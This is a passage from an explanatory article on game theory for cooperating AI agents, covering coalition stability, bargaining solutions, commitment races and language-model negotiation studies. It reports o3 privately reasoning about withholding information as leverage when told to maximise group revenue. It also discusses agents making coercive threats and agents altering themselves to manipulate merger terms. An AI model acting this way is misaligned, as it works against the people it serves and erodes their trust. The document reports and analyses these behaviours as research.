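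δ reflects patience from one round to the next, so it depends on how long a round lasts. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ of about 0.95 if it can renegotiate once a year, and about 0.999994 if it can do so every hour. Software agents that exchange offers in seconds would have a δ even closer to 1, unless negotiations were likely to break down.

For each round spent outside the full coalition, the group loses 1 − δ times the earnings it forgoes. If a pair earns 90 while the full group could earn 120, one more round of holding out loses the group 3 when δ is 0.9 and 0.03 when δ is 0.999. As δ approaches 1, this loss shrinks to almost nothing, but the difference between a final share of 10 and one of 55 is still 45.

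Fast negotiation is not harmful if the full coalition eventually forms, because the same calculation shows that the total loss from the delay shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. The danger is that the coalition never forms, which Heitzig can neither prove nor rule out for fast negotiators that can leave unilaterally and divide immediate gains. Those conditions are probably the most realistic ones for AI agents.

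Changing the sharing rule would help. Under the rule used so far, signatories divide the change in their payoffs each round. Under *far-sighted sharing*, they divide the change in their expected long-run payoffs, including the effects of later agreements. For example, a country joining a carbon market would consider the long-run effects of its membership, not just this year's costs.

Players base their decisions on long-run payoffs, and joining the full coalition raises every player's long-run payoff if that coalition would last. Heitzig proves that if the signatories of every agreement are also, as a group, at least as well off in the long run as they would be without it, the full coalition forms within *n* − 1 steps, under either exit rule and at any δ.

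That condition depends on how the players behave, so a designer cannot check it from the payoffs alone. Far-sighted sharing is also harder to calculate, because the payments and the negotiations affect each other. The payments can become very large as δ approaches 1, and the model assumes that agents can always make them.

Heitzig also recommends requiring the others' consent to leave, which software agents could arrange with deposits that they forfeit if they exit. But the players in the model never regret being bound, because they have no private information, make no mistakes and live in a world that doesn't change. Real agents might regret it, since these conditions may not hold for them.

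### Language models choosing their groups

These results assume that a coalition of all the agents earns the most. This is often false for teams of language models, since each additional agent costs money and can introduce errors. In a simulation by Eslami, adding agents only when they were worth their cost achieved 99.5% of the best possible result with about two of the eight available agents, while using all eight achieved 38.8%. The simulation used artificial payoffs and no real language models.

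In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had real models choose their groups. They treat the choice as a *hedonic game*, in which each agent cares only about who is in its group. Agents don't negotiate over money, and each belongs to exactly one group. A grouping is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather work alone or move to another existing group, whether or not that group wants the agent.

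Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable grouping. In one of the paper's examples, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25, but each earns 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving.

Guo and colleagues prove that a stable grouping exists, and that agents can find it efficiently, if three conditions hold. More capable agents must add at least as much value to a group as less capable ones, any move that benefits an agent must also raise the total value of all groups, and agents' errors in comparing groups must be less than half the smallest difference in value between two groups. The researchers put that difference at 0.08, so the errors would have to be under 0.04. They measured errors of 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, so the guarantee does not apply to any of these models.

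The experiment had six agents, two from each model, and 200 questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, one agent could change groups, and an episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers compared several ways of asking agents for their preferences, running 400 episodes for each. In their own prompt, they asked agents to compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, and estimate each group's value and coordination cost before choosing.

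| How agents chose | Stable groupings | Same preference when asked again | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28% | – | 58% |
| Highest immediate value | 52% | 71% | 69% |
| Direct question | 42% | 64% | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 63% | 79% | 77% |
| Structured comparison of groups | 73% | 86% | 81% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than accurate judgement. They also derive a lower bound of 35% for the share of stable groupings under the structured prompt, and the observed share was 73%. But one factor in that calculation, 0.90, comes from the same experiment. Using the theoretical value instead lowers the bound to about 14%.

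The link between consistency and stability is also partly built into the test. The researchers called a grouping stable if the agents, when asked again, said they did not want to move. An agent that repeats its answers will pass more often, even if its answers are wrong.

By the study's formula for the value of a group, the agents were usually wrong. Each agent would score more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any group, because the formula penalizes coordination heavily. The only stable arrangement is therefore for all six to work alone, yet the agents formed groups of about two on average. The difference between the scores alone and in a group is larger than any of the measured errors, so the agents cannot have been judging groups by anything like this formula. The figure of 0.08 for the smallest difference is also incorrect, because two possible partners for one of the GPT-4 agents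 differ in value by only 0.003. The guarantee would therefore require errors below 0.002.

The share of correct answers is better evidence that the structured prompt led to useful groups, because it does not depend on the formula. Mixed teams answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 68% to 76% for single-model teams. However, teams of only GPT-4 or only Claude were more stable. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

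The stability test checked only whether any single agent wanted to move. It would not detect two agents that both wanted to leave their groups and form a new pair, the kind of departure that breaks up the three-agent job at *p* = 90.

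## Bargaining over the gains

Several divisions can be stable at once, as in the three-agent job when a pair could earn 70, and the agents then have to agree on one.

A *bargaining problem* consists of the payoff combinations the parties could agree on and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. No party will knowingly accept less than its disagreement payoff. A good agreement is also *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other available agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. Many agreements usually meet both conditions, and the parties rank them differently.

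Suppose agents A and B can use a computing cluster for 100 hours, but only if they agree how to divide the time. Each hour an agent uses is worth 1 to it, and B has only 50 hours of work to do. Their payoffs then add up to at most 100, B can get at most 50, and both get 0 if they disagree.

### Two fair divisions

In 1950, Nash listed four properties that a fair solution should have and proved that only one solution has them all.

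- **Pareto optimality:** The parties waste nothing.
- **Symmetry:** Parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs.
- **Invariance:** The scale used to measure each party's utility makes no difference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the example, it gives A and B 50 each, because 50 × 50 is 2,500, while a split of 60 and 40 yields only 2,400. B's limit of 50 hours does not change the result, because symmetry would give 50 each without it, and the limit rules out only divisions that the agents would not have chosen.

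Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth property in 1975. They thought the most a party could hope for should affect the outcome, even if the party doesn't get it. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get from any acceptable agreement. A could hope for 100 and B for 50, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces independence with *monotonicity*. If one party's options improve while the other's best possible payoff stays the same, the first party should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose A and B can choose payoffs of 0 and 100, 75 and 75, 100 and 0, or any mixture of these. The Nash solution is 75 each. If payoffs of 100 for A and 70 for B also become possible, then for any payoff to A, B can get at least as much as before. But the product of the payoffs is now highest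 at 100 and 70, so B drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give each 76.9.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) says the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a stronger property, that better options never make anyone worse off. The cluster example shows that it does not. If B found work for all 100 hours, A would drop from 66.7 hours to 50.

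### What alternating offers predict

Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of bargaining in 1982. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ.

Leave aside B's limit for now, and let *x* be the share that a proposer can get. The other party could refuse and become the proposer one round later, which is worth δ*x* to it now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δ*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives

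*x* = 1 / (1 + δ).

The game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the parties agree in the first round. If both have the same discount factor δ, the proposer gets 66.7% when δ is 0.5, 52.6% when δ is 0.9, and close to half when δ is close to 1. If one party is more patient, it gets more. For example, if δ is 0.99 for A and 0.98 for B, A gets 67% when it makes the first offer.

With B's limit restored and a δ of 0.9 for both, B could claim at most 50 as the proposer, so A can offer 45 and keep 55. As δ approaches 1, the division approaches 50 each, which is the Nash solution and not the Kalai–Smorodinsky one. Equally patient agents that exchange offers quickly therefore have a strategic reason to expect the Nash solution, even if they think it unfair.

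### Three or more parties

Rubinstein's prediction of a unique division does not hold when three parties must all consent. If the discount factor δ is above 0.5, any division can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium, even one that gives a single party everything.

Suppose everyone expects A to get 80 out of 100, and B and C to get 10 each. If B proposes a different split, at least one of the other two would get 50 or less. If everyone also expects that party to get all 100 in the next round after refusing, then refusing is worth 100δ, which is more than 50, so B's proposal fails. This doesn't work with two parties, because a proposer can satisfy the only other party with 100δ and keep the rest.

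Patient agents in a group therefore need some shared expectation about the division, since the bargaining procedure doesn't supply one. A formula could supply it, but not every formula extends well to groups. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and C gains 100 from any agreement they reach. Each could get at most 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives all three 50, although C could have 100 without leaving A or B with less. The Nash solution gives A and B 50 each and C 100.

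### When fairness norms clash

In the cluster example, A does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B under the Nash solution. If A insists on 66.7 and B on 50, their demands total 116.7 and both get nothing, even though each is asking only for what a respectable principle allows.

Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. They illustrate it with a game in which two agents each choose one of two concerts. The agents get payoffs of 4 and 1 if both choose the first concert, 2 each if both choose the second, and 0 each if they choose differently. An agent that wants the highest total prefers the first concert, and one that wants equality prefers the second. Tossing a coin to decide which concert both attend maximises the product of their average payoffs (3 × 1.5).

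If one concert instead gave payoffs of 3 and 2 and the other 2 and 3, every impartial norm would select the coin toss. Disagreement over norms is therefore a problem mainly when the parties are in different positions. Even then, impartial norms rule out some demands, such as a demand for payoffs of 1 and 11 when 15 and 10 are available.

Stastny and colleagues then trained agents separately and paired them up. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. They did much worse in games with several cooperative outcomes if they had learned different norms.

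In one such game, two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. They earned the highest total by always collecting coins together, but this benefited one of them more. A norm that penalised inequality let the other agent sometimes take a coin alone. In the table, a score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two norms, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

| | Agent 2 maximises the total | Agent 2 penalises inequality | Agent 2 accepts either norm |
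|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent 1 penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Agent 1 accepts either norm** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When paired agents followed different norms, the score was 0.12 with the norms assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. This is probably because each agent followed the norm that favoured itself in the first case and the one that favoured its partner in the second. Agents also sometimes mistook a partner's different norm for defection and punished it.

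Accepting either norm helped a lot, but a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's norm. Developers therefore have a reason to make their agents stubborn, and if they all do, the deals fail again.

### Private information

So far, each party has known what an agreement is worth to the other. In practice, a seller rarely knows the most a buyer would pay, and the buyer can gain by understating it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule can then guarantee every beneficial sale, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or somebody has to take part at an expected loss. Their theorem applies when both valuations are private and neither party can be sure that a sale would benefit both.

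Suppose the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In a well-known equilibrium, both exaggerate so much that they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than it costs the seller. They miss 44% of the sales that would have benefited both. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only 16% of the possible gains. No other rule does better on average in this case.

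If a buyer and seller can bargain over several rounds, the buyer can hold out to show that it values the item less, but the delay reduces the gains from trade. Agents that could verify each other's valuations would avoid the problem, because the theorem assumes that parties can lie about their valuations.

### Threats and rushed commitments

Under the Nash solution, a party gets more if its own disagreement payoff rises or the other's falls. Suppose A could wipe B's stored data if the talks about the cluster fail, which would lower B's payoff by 40 and A's by 10. The disagreement point moves from 0 each to −10 for A and −40 for B, and the Nash solution moves from 50 each to 65 for A and 35 for B. A gains 15 from the threat, even though it would lose 10 by carrying it out.

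B can ignore this threat, like the earlier one to wreck a shared server, unless A has committed to carrying it out, for instance by running a program that wipes the data automatically. B might commit never to give in, which removes A's reason to make the threat. But if A has already committed, both lose. The same logic applies to threats between whole value systems.

Parties can also waste resources without hostility. If A builds a fallback worth 20, its share under the Nash solution rises from 50 to 60 even if it never uses the fallback, so A would spend up to 10 to build one.

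An agent can also try to end the haggling by committing to a demand before the other agent does. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's client and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0.

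An assistant that insists on its client's favourite slot gets the client 3 if the other assistant gives way and 0 if it doesn't. Giving way to the other's favourite gets the client 1. Insisting is therefore the better choice if the probability that the other will give way is more than one third. If both assistants believe the other is that likely to give way, both insist and both clients get 0. Being able to read each other's code does not prevent this, because each side may submit a program that always insists, expecting the other's program to read it and give in.

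The first agent to commit wins if the other notices in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows what the other wants or whether the other has already committed. Researchers call this a *commitment race*.

### Safe Pareto improvements

One proposed remedy is a *safe Pareto improvement*, in which the parties change the game in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have played the original. They do not have to agree on a fair division. For example, two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both avoid the losses of fighting, and the stronger side keeps its advantage.

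Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyze a version of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In Chicken, two agents, A and B, each choose to dare or swerve, and the worst result comes when both dare. In this version, B can also concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0. B never concedes, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, so it becomes useful if the agents can pay each other.

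The agents commit to a new procedure. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two notes determine what the agents do and who pays whom.

| What A and B write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A writes "dare", B writes "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve", B writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays it 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", a random draw makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

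Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the agents' incentives do not change. An agent that would have dared in the original game should still write "dare" in the new one, but no outcome is worse and most are better. A and B can therefore both accept the change even if each is convinced that the other would have backed down.

The argument requires that commitments are binding, that agents never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the last condition formally. It may not hold for language models, since changing only the wording affected cooperation in the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues.

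A safe improvement also requires something to gain. With payments, one always exists if no outcome that might occur already has the highest possible total payoff. If some outcomes do, a safe improvement exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player has another possible payoff. Chicken without the option to concede fails this test because every outcome except mutual daring has the highest total, 6, and neither player gets the same payoff in all three.

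For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both agents write "dare". The agents would then swerve or dare so that they can make this payment and still get their original payoffs. If each writes "dare" one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the agents keep what the buyer pays for it. But the buyer would profit if both wrote "dare", so the scheme works only if the buyer cannot influence the agents.

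A safe improvement also makes breakdown less harmful but doesn't prevent it. Both agents may still write "dare" and get −2 each when they could have had 4. Many safe improvements usually exist, so the agents have to bargain over which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common but harder to agree on.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default demand and a set of fallback outcomes it would accept if the defaults clash. When they clash, the programs choose an outcome that is in every program's set, or stick to their defaults if there is none. If nobody punishes a program for having fallbacks, an agent loses nothing by accepting outcomes that give the other agent no more than that agent's worst Pareto-optimal payoff. If all agents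 do this, each gets at least its own worst Pareto-optimal payoff.

In the scheduling game, this guarantees each client a payoff of 1, for instance if they meet in slot 3. But in the cluster example, A's worst Pareto-optimal payoff is 50 and B's is 0, so B is guaranteed nothing. Agents have no similar reason to offer more, because a generous fallback may encourage the other agent to refuse outcomes that are better for the agent offering it.

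### How language models bargain

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, mainly at Yale, had five models negotiate over consumer goods 15,000 times. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The buyer was told the most it could pay and the seller the least it could accept, but neither was told the other's limit. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products, while any deal on the other 200 would leave at least one side with a loss. The seller posted a price first, and the two then had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and binding offers. The prompts included expert advice, such as to open with an ambitious offer.

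The table covers the products for which a deal could benefit both sides. The shares of the gains count only completed deals.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals completed as buyer | Deals completed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
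| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Hard bargaining did not lose o3 any deals. As a seller, it opened at three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. With only five models, it's hard to tell which habits caused these results.

Sellers took 63% of the gains on average, but posting the first price did not guarantee an advantage. The seller got 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 played itself and 67.7% when o3 played itself.

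Some models also accepted less than their disagreement payoff, breaking the most basic rule of bargaining. When no beneficial deal was possible and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to pressure. The agents could only threaten to walk away, so the experiment does not test extortion or commitment races.

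Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller models to negotiate. After Qwen3-14B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, it won a larger share of the gains as a seller, but its deal rate with GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99% but erased most of the increase in its share. The outcome reward was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one at a loss, so it gave the model little incentive to hold out.

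Delay can substantially reduce the gains even when agents almost always agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied supply-chain negotiations with private information. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to delay.

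The level of patience set in an agent's prompt had the strongest influence on the division of the gains, which fits Rubinstein's emphasis on patience. A firm can tell its agent to act more patiently than the firm's own costs justify, but if both sides do this, they may take longer to reach a deal.

Knowing what the other side wants seems to help agents less than one might expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents about their partner's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient.

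In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. The researchers then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This may be compatible with the strong effect of prompted patience, since the agents were swapping books rather than haggling over a price that lost value with delay. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

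## Whether agents need to share goals

Agents have to bargain because they want different things, but shared values do not necessarily make cooperation easy. "Shared values" can mean four things, and their effects in the prisoner's dilemma differ.

| What the agents share | Example | Effect in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The same goal for the world | Both want as many points as possible, whoever gets them | No dilemma, because cooperating always adds 1 to the total |
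| The same self-regarding goal | Each wants points for itself | The dilemma remains |
| Concern for one another | Each mainly wants points for itself but also cares about the other's | No dilemma if each gives the other's points more than half the weight of its own |
| Common rules of conduct | Each keeps its promises, whatever else it wants | No dilemma once both promise to cooperate, if breaking a promise costs an agent more than 1 |

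Two copies of a program can have identically worded goals and still be rivals. If each copy wants to fill "my account", they want different things, because "my" refers to a different account for each. Two agents that want the world to have more trees are not rivals, since every new tree serves both agents' goals.

### Why the same goal is not enough

Agents that want the same thing for the world have no reason to cheat one another, but they can still fail to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which both players receive the same reward. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The reward is 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning on a light, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. Either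 player can also end the game for a small reward.

If both knew that "on" meant cat, they would earn 10 every time, but they cannot agree on a code in advance. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *q*, signalling earns 20*q* − 10 on average, so it beats the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only if *q* is above 0.75. Models from different developers often signalled anyway and scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog.

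Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time before it was told this, but only about 5% of the time after. The models acted as if their copies would find the same code natural, but the models themselves had no consistent code.

Giving the agents a common rule worked better. When Hayler and colleagues told them to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the wall. But the same rule made them too cautious in other games, where they could have established a code as they played.

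Some models coordinate well without talking. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied teams that had to divide up targets, and found that success depended strongly on the model. With five of the seven models, agents whose choices clashed agreed on a solution in the first round more than 90% of the time.

Agents told to pursue a common goal may also fail to adopt it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending information was free, and they told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfect team would have, teams of o3-mini 50% and teams of o3 only 17%.

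The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request, so it was able to do the work, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. In 39% of its private reasoning entries, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although it gained nothing from this. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared almost tripled its output.

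Some shortfalls in this experiment don't show unwillingness to help. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version but reached only 17% when software made the requests. It may have received more requests than it could handle. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agents may also share a goal without knowing it. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues that this uncertainty can recreate the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A can give up 1 point to give B 2. A values B's points as much as its own if they share a goal for the world, and not at all if B's goal is unrelated. A therefore expects to gain by cooperating only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to share its goal.

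### Merging two goals into one

Agents with different goals might create a common one. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this in *trade or merge?* (2008), starting by comparing agents to companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company's employees still have their own goals, and keeping them working toward the company's goals costs money for as long as it exists.

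Two AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and handing over everything they own to it. They would need to check its design only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. The original AIs would still have to bargain over the weights, but only once.

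The reason for using a weighted average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 as part of an argument for utilitarianism. The theorem has two conditions.

- **Expected utility:** Each party and the merged agent rank uncertain prospects by *expected utility*, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes.
- **Pareto:** If every party thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, so does the merged agent. If at least one party also strictly prefers it, so does the merged agent.

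Under these conditions, the merged agent must maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. The proof scales each party's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and sets the merged agent's utility to 0 when both parties get their worst outcomes.

1. Consider two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In one, either A gets *a* and B gets *b*, or both get 0. In the other, either A gets *a* and B gets 0, or A gets 0 and B gets *b*.
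2. Both lotteries give A an even chance of *a* and B an even chance of *b*. Neither party prefers one to the other, so the merged agent doesn't either.
3. The merged agent's utility when A gets *a* and B gets *b* must therefore equal its utility when only A gains plus its utility when only B gains.
4. A is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and having a probability *a* of its best outcome. If B gets 0 either way, the merged agent must be indifferent too, so its utility is proportional to *a*. The same reasoning applies to *b*.
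5. The merged agent's utility is therefore *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed weights.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that a weighted sum follows even from the weaker condition that the merged agent is indifferent whenever all the parties are. The rest of the Pareto condition rules out ignoring a party or working against it. Neither condition determines how large each weight should be.

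### The trouble with a weighted sum

Ngo objects that a weighted sum may be a poor way to combine two parties' interests. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 cakes, and each values every additional cake as much as the last. If the merged agent gives one party's utility more weight, it gives that party all the cakes. If it weights them equally, every division is equally good, so the slightest difference in cost could make it give everything to one party.

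The example depends on each cake adding the same utility. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give each party 50 cakes, and doubling Alice's weight gives her 80 and Bob 20.

Even if every cake is worth the same, both may want the merger. Suppose their combined money would buy 100 cakes at the normal price, but one of them, chosen at random, will be able to buy cakes at half price. If they split the money equally, each gets 50 or 100 cakes, for an average of 75. A merged agent with equal weights would spend all the money on the cheaper cakes, so each party would have an even chance of 200 cakes or none, for an average of 100.

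Ngo accepts this but replies that such a merger is fragile. Each party may gain by lying about its costs, and whoever turns out to get no cake has a reason to break the deal. A friend of Alice's could also divert Bob's money to Alice by offering a small discount on cakes for her.

Dai had found a similar problem two months after proposing mergers. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gives the example of one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product takes up at least 60% of the universe and 0 otherwise, so they can't both succeed. If the paperclip plan has a 90% chance of success and the staple plan 80%, a merged agent that weights the two utilities equally will always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Changing the weights could only make the merged agent always choose staples or leave it indifferent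 between the two.

Tossing a coin would give one AI a 45% chance of success and the other a 40% chance, and both might prefer that to a war. But an agent that maximises expected utility cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two results.

The AIs can get around this by tossing the coin first and then building a successor with only the winner's goal. More generally, when the parties agree on the probabilities, they can reach any efficient agreement by building an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, if necessary after a random draw. But the draw only works if the loser cannot back out afterwards.

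Different beliefs can also keep agents from merging. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and loses 2 by trying a combination. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Acting separately, each would try its own guess, because it expects to gain 2.7 from the contents. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, worth only 1.35, and would try neither, so both AIs would refuse to merge.

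A merger would also require each party to know the other's goals, and current language models have no explicit utility function to inspect. Even with perfect inspection, an agent could manipulate the terms by changing itself before the merger so that it really does hate any outcome in which it gets little cake, and then demanding a larger share. Dai suggests that the parties could look for each other's original goals in their training records. Ngo doubts that this would work between equally intelligent agents, since one side's skill at deception would match the other's skill at detecting it.

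### Agreeing on a procedure instead of a goal

Ngo proposes that the members of a coalition should agree on how to make decisions rather than on a single goal. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. Ngo calls such a group a *coalitional agent*.

A simple example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If Alice cuts the cake 60–40, Bob takes the larger piece, so Alice does best by cutting it equally. Neither needs to trust the other or reveal any preferences.

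For larger coalitions, Ngo suggests that members could combine their forecasts in a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on goals. Such a procedure can handle problems that nobody foresaw when the members agreed to it, and it leaves each member with some power. If Alice and Bob control different decisions, they may interfere with each other's plans. A single agent that served both could avoid this waste, but if they put Alice in charge, she might have no reason to keep serving Bob's interests. Ngo compares this with democracy, where people accept some inefficiency so that no one has to be trusted with all the power.

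Incentive compatibility is harder to achieve than the cake example suggests. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 80 and the vanilla half at 20, while Bob values each at 50. If Alice cuts two pieces she values equally, she gets 50. But if she knows Bob's tastes, she can add a sliver of chocolate to the vanilla half, which Bob will then choose, and keep a piece worth nearly 80 to her. Bob still gets slightly more than half by his own standards, but Alice has gained by being strategic.

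The requirement may also rule out very little. If members would lie to a procedure in predictable ways, a designer can build those lies into the procedure, so that members can report honestly and get the same result. Ngo describes the approach as tentative, and it does not yet have a formal theory.

### Are rules of conduct only stored strategies?

Dai and Ngo also disagree about why agents with different final goals cooperate. Ngo gives the example of honesty boxes in small towns, where customers take goods from an unattended stall and leave the money. The customers want different things in life, but the seller can trust them because they share a rule against stealing.

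Dai replies that ordinary game theory explains this. Suppose the goods are worth 5, the chance that somebody sees a theft is 1%, and a thief who is seen loses a reputation worth 1,000. The expected loss from stealing is 10, so even a selfish customer pays. People may follow a stored rule to avoid the calculation, which would explain why they don't steal even when everyone else is away. But Dai doubts that such rules matter much when the stakes are high, because it is then worth recalculating the best strategy.

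Ngo thinks "stored" is the wrong description because individuals did not derive these rules from their own goals. Groups instil rules in their members, much as training instils habits in an AI. Ngo argues that game theory is badly suited to studying groups that shape their members, because it derives each agent's strategy from its final goals.

The two views predict different behaviour when an agent has time to think and could gain a lot from a theft that nobody would discover. The agent will steal if its rules are only stored strategies, but it might not if they were instilled.

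Language models provide some support for both sides. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed to a pool even when every contribution was wasted, which looks more like a trained habit than a calculation. But recent models defect almost every time when told to maximise their own points in a single round, so a short instruction can override such habits. The habits are not always cooperative either, since o3 treated free information as a bargaining chip.

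Rules of conduct can be useful even if Dai is right. Cooperation is usually only one of several equilibria, and agents that share a rule can expect one another to choose the same equilibrium. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that language-model agents could commit themselves to values and norms instead of revealing their utility functions or source code. These commitments could cover many situations at once, but agents would need a way to detect others that falsely claim to have principles.

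### How a norm can hold three agents together

Game theory can represent an instilled rule as a deduction from an agent's payoff when the agent breaks the rule. In the three-agent job at *p* = 90, an equal split of the 120 gives each agent 40, but any two can leave and earn 90 together, or 45 each.

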